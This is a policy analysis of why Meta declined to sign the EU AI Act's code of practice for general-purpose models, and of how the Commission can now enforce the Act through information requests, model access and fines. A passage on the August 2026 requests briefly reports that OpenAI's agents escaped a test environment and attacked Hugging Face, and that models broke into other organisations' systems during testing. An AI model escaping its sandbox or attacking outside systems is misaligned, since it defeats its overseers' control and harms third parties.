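The European Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It had 26 names, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By early September 2026, the Commission's list was down to 21, plus xAI, but it still included the best-known developers from the first list.

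| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| The whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| The safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, among others |

Some companies signed without much enthusiasm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on the day of Kaplan's post that his company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups.

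Google's reservations come closest to Meta's. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was better than the early drafts, but that the Act and the code still risked slowing AI in Europe. It worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. These objections are more precise than anything in Kaplan's post. Google evidently decided it was better to sign and argue about how the AI Office applied the code than to stay out.

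xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. In the statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it "supports AI safety". For transparency and copyright, it has to show the Commission that it complies by other means. xAI's choice matters for judging Meta's, because it shows that a company could turn down the chapters it disliked and sign the rest. If Meta's problem was outside evaluation, it could have signed the other two chapters. If its problem was copyright, it could have done what xAI did.

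Mistral is the most useful comparison because it had more in common with Meta than most signatories did. It releases open weights, its chief executive argued in 2023 against regulating models at all, and in July 2025 it joined the call for a two-year pause. Yet ITPro's report on Kaplan's post already listed it as a signatory. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also asked for the pause and later signed, so a company could evidently want a delay and still accept the code.

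Mistral may have had a commercial reason to sign. Bengio and his allies had predicted that compliance would work as a label of trust, and a company that sells to European businesses has more use for such a label than Meta does. The comparison is also imperfect because the safety chapter applies only above the compute threshold, so it would burden Mistral less if its open models were smaller than Meta's largest.

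### Possible explanations for the refusal

Kaplan's explanation was legal caution, and Meta had some reason to be cautious. It had recently fought European regulators over its use of personal data for training, and the Commission was investigating it under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. But Google and Microsoft, which also have many lawyers and long experience with European regulators, signed the code.

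Meta also doesn't seem to oppose European codes in general, since a year later, in July 2026, it signed a different voluntary code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content. Meta's head of public policy in Europe gave the company's reasons in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). He also warned against showing people too many labels and making the rules more complex. Google had given similar warnings when it signed the code four days earlier.

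The labelling code is quite prescriptive. A company that makes an image generator has to attach signed metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, and offer a free tool for detecting them (PPC Land, 2026). Meta accepted this level of detail for labels, but the code it refused covers what a company trains on and whether it can safely release a model, which matter much more to Meta's business.

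This fits the idea that Meta was protecting its practice of releasing open weights. Kaplan complained about hurdles for open-source models in February 2025, and the safety chapter makes it harder to justify releasing the weights of a very capable model. Meta was also planning more ambitious models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* reported in July 2025 that the company was spending billions on trying to build superintelligence. But Kaplan didn't mention open source in the July post. Meta has since kept its best models closed, yet *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that it still hadn't signed. The European Commission set no deadline, so Meta could have signed at any time.

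Concerns about copyright may also have played a part. American authors had sued Meta for training Llama on books from pirate libraries, and a federal judge did not rule in its favour on the training until June 2025. Meta may therefore have been reluctant to make new promises about copyright. Google listed copyright among its concerns, and xAI turned down the copyright chapter. But Anthropic was also facing a lawsuit over pirated books, and it signed every chapter. Kaplan never mentioned copyright in the post, so the evidence is circumstantial.

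Meta could also expect sympathy from the Trump administration. In February 2025, Kaplan told the Munich Security Conference that Meta would raise discriminatory treatment with President Trump. Meyer reports the remark as part of the dispute over the Digital Markets Act, so it wasn't specifically about the code. According to ITPro, Trump had called for a pause of the AI Act. After the first signatures, his administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

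Political support like this makes refusing less risky, since a company may expect its government to object if the Commission fines it. But it doesn't explain why Meta refused and the other American companies didn't, because Google had the same support. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

None of these explanations accounts well for Meta's refusal of the transparency chapter, which mostly consists of a form for documenting a model. Most likely, Meta disliked some of the copyright and safety measures, saw little benefit in signing the rest, and had less to fear from refusing than a European company would. Only Meta's internal discussions could show how much each reason mattered.

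### Did LeCun have any part in it?

LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist in July 2025, but there is no evidence that he helped make the decision, and no comment by him on the refusal has turned up. The text of Kaplan's post that TheFly published doesn't mention him, and neither do the reports by Kroet and ITPro.

LeCun's arguments also differed from Kaplan's. Kaplan complained that the code went beyond the AI Act, whereas LeCun objected to parts of the Act itself because he thought it regulated research and development. If the chairs had kept strictly to the wording of Article 55, they would have met Kaplan's objection about scope but not LeCun's objection to the Act.

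## What does refusal mean now that the rules can be enforced?

Meta has to obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the code. Refusing to sign isn't an offence, but it left Meta without the simplest way to prove that it complies. For a year this hardly mattered, because the Commission couldn't yet punish providers that broke the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests later that month, and the officials who have discussed them in public have not named Meta as a recipient.

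### What Meta gave up

Because Meta did not sign the code, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require it to show by other adequate means that it complies. Suppose officials ask Google and Meta how they test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. Google can describe how it follows the code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate, so the officials only need to check that Google did what it promised. Meta must first persuade them that its own method is adequate.

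In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company in Meta's position carry out a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with those in the code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine, so a signatory could pay less than Meta for the same breach.

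The suggested gap analysis gives some support to the fear that officials will judge every provider by the code. So does an account by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials will expect Meta to match even the code's measures that go further than the Act, such as outside evaluation. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. Meta could argue in court that its internal tests satisfy Article 55, and the recital on testing would support that argument.

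Signatories also had a head start, because the AI Office planned to spend the first year working closely with providers, "in particular" those that adhered to the code, according to the Commission text reproduced by EUbusiness. Mätzler found the office very cooperative that year. But in March 2026 an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported. Most of the best-known developers had signed the code by then, so signing evidently doesn't make a company open with its regulator.

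### Which of Meta's models must comply already?

Models already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains. The extension applies to individual models, not to companies, so some of Meta's models must comply now and others needn't yet.

| Model | Released | Must comply by | Can the Commission already fine Meta over it? |
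|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Its first day on the EU market | Yes, once it is on the EU market |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Its first day on the EU market | Yes |

Muse Spark replaced Llama 4 as Meta's top model. It came out eight months after the duties began, so Meta gets no extra time to comply. It doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption either, because Meta kept its weights private. The duties would apply even if Meta only used the model to run the assistant in WhatsApp or Instagram for European users, because the European Commission also counts models that a provider builds into its own products. If Muse Spark is above the compute threshold, Meta has the safety duties as well.

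Under the transition rules, Meta has no obligations until August 2027 for the largest Llama 3.1, which is far above the threshold, but it already needs a copyright policy and a training summary for the much smaller Muse Glimmer. The legislators presumably wanted to spare companies from reconstructing records for models they had already finished. Meta's refusal has therefore had no legal consequences so far for the models it was offering at the time.

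### From a question to a fine

Suppose Muse Spark is above the threshold and on the EU market, and the AI Office doubts that Meta tested it properly. The office would probably start with a technical compliance dialogue. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these dialogues remain its "first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases in which they aren't enough.

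The first formal step is a request for information. It can cover the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else needed to judge whether Meta complies. Article 91 requires the Commission to state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Meta's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

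Suspicion can also come from outside the office. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. A business that builds on a Meta model can complain that Meta has broken the rules, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can supply the facts for an inquiry. Such complaints matter more for Meta than for a company with few business users, because many firms have built products on Llama. Few of them may want to complain about a supplier they depend on, though the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) promises to treat reports confidentially.

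If Meta's answers leave doubts, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it, so officials don't have to rely on Meta's account of its own tests. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Commission can then require corrective measures. If a document is missing, Meta would have to produce it. If a model helps attackers too much, the Commission could require stronger safeguards.

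In a serious case, the Commission can ask Meta to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. This would work well against a closed model, since Meta could switch off access for European users. It would work badly against weights that people have already downloaded, so the power is weakest against the kind of release that LeCun defends. The Commission could still fine Meta afterwards, but that wouldn't make the model safer.

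It is also unclear how much Meta fears being shut out of Europe. In 2024 it chose to withhold its multimodal Llama models and its assistant from the EU. Restricting an experimental model might do Meta little harm, but restricting one that runs inside Instagram would affect a service that Europeans use every day and that earns Meta money.

### How large could the fine be?

The fine does not have to wait until the end of this process. Under Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure. All of these have the same ceiling:

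maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for any larger company. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, which makes its maximum roughly $6 billion. The calculation uses turnover from the financial year before the decision, so the maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on Meta's 2026 revenue.

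A first fine would probably be far below this maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and submitting a document late is much less serious than releasing a dangerous model without tests. Its €890 million fine against Google gives an idea of how much it is willing to demand from a large American company, though that fine was under another law with its own ceiling.

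Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office also supervises some of Meta's products, because its remit now covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those built into very large platforms such as Facebook and Instagram (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). For these systems, as distinct from the models inside them, it can also carry out inspections and impose daily penalties. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft procedure that would give it five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years.

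### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers within a month of gaining them, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while the law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits the news reports better. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had acted that week, and Borak (2026) reported the requests the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which may be the source of the later date.

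One set of questions concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. She said some providers of advanced models had not received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

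The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers had given only cursory information about their data, or none.

Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv and Mondaq say that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, while Boursorama and Borak use that figure for all the companies that received a request. In an October interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her figures add up to about 30, so "more than 30" is most likely the total.

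The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. For AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a false or misleading answer. Article 91, which applies to models, has no such option, and the provider "shall supply" the information. In practice, according to Euractiv, the Commission would repeat an unanswered request before fining anyone.

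The safety questions show that Meta could gain little by refusing to sign the code if its aim was to avoid scrutiny of particular practices. The Commission is asking about outside evaluation, where Meta had its strongest case that the code exceeded the Act. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how to do this. A company can't decline to discuss the matter on the ground that it never signed the code. It can answer truthfully that it relies on its own staff, and the Commission would then have to decide whether that is enough under Article 55.

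Companies that had signed the code also received questions. Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also reports. Both had signed the whole code, yet both had recently disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face.

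### Did Meta receive one?

There is no public evidence that it did. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Virkkunen later said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, but she did not give a full list.

Meta would be a plausible recipient of a formal letter. It builds advanced models, it hasn't signed the code, and Borak lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI as a company whose models had been involved in recent hacking incidents. The AI Office is also more likely to need a formal letter for a company it has had little contact with. But Meta may have talked to the office regularly anyway. The dialogue isn't limited to signatories, and a company can publish its training summary and answer informal questions without joining the code.

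When the EU's ban on AI tools that make sexualised fakes of real people took effect in December 2026, the Commission asked Meta, Apple and Google how they protect their users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. It asked under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, so the questions aren't evidence of whether Meta complies with the EU's rules for model providers.

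In mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its August requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which also notes that a request doesn't establish a breach. By then, no formal proceeding or fine against Meta under the rules for models had become public, and Meta had not announced that it would sign.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

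The office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, the Commission told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Both 36 and 38 are far below the 100 safety staff that Bengio and the other safety chairs had asked for a year earlier.

The chairs wrote the chapter with at most 15 providers in mind. If there were 15, a team of 38 could assign two or three people to each. Those people would have to read long reports, check the statistics behind them and perhaps repeat some of the tests. If the number of models above the threshold grows as fast as the chairs feared, the ratio of staff to providers will get worse.

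The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office has outside help. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and his subjects include model testing. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the safety chairs had recommended. None of this replaces permanent staff who know a company's systems well, but a whistleblower can tell a small team where to look.

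A shortage of staff could help Meta or hurt it. Officials need more time to assess an unfamiliar safety method than to check a company against the code, so if they are busy they might put off examining Meta's. They might equally lose patience and ask why Meta doesn't do what the others do.

### Who wants the Commission to use its powers?

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the office to focus its small staff on the developers of the most capable models. She also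 wanted it to act before a disaster, particularly on biological risks and loss of control, where there may be no visible warning.

Some businesses also wanted action. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which had supported rules for foundation models in 2023, complained that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence". The Commission has since become blunter. After the first requests, a spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment reported. Virkkunen told interviewers that competition might push companies to release products they hadn't tested enough. She said a company that describes its own system as very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

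The main pressure in the other direction comes from Washington. After the Commission announced its fine against Google, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". That case wasn't about AI models, but a fine against Meta under the AI Act would invite the same response. The Commission has to weigh such a fine against trade and security interests that matter far more to most governments than a missing safety report. But Soares reports that members of Congress were proposing that developers be able to suspend or shut down models that pose severe risks, which is hard to reconcile with treating European safety checks as an attack on American companies.

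These pressures may influence which kind of case comes first. A missing training summary is the easiest breach to prove, because the company has either published one or it hasn't. A case about inadequate safety testing would need expert judgment, a lot of staff time and an argument about what Article 55 requires, and Meta would contest all of it. An overstretched office facing threats from Washington has good reasons to start with a missing summary. That would show that the law can be enforced, but it would do little about the dangers that led Bengio to support it.
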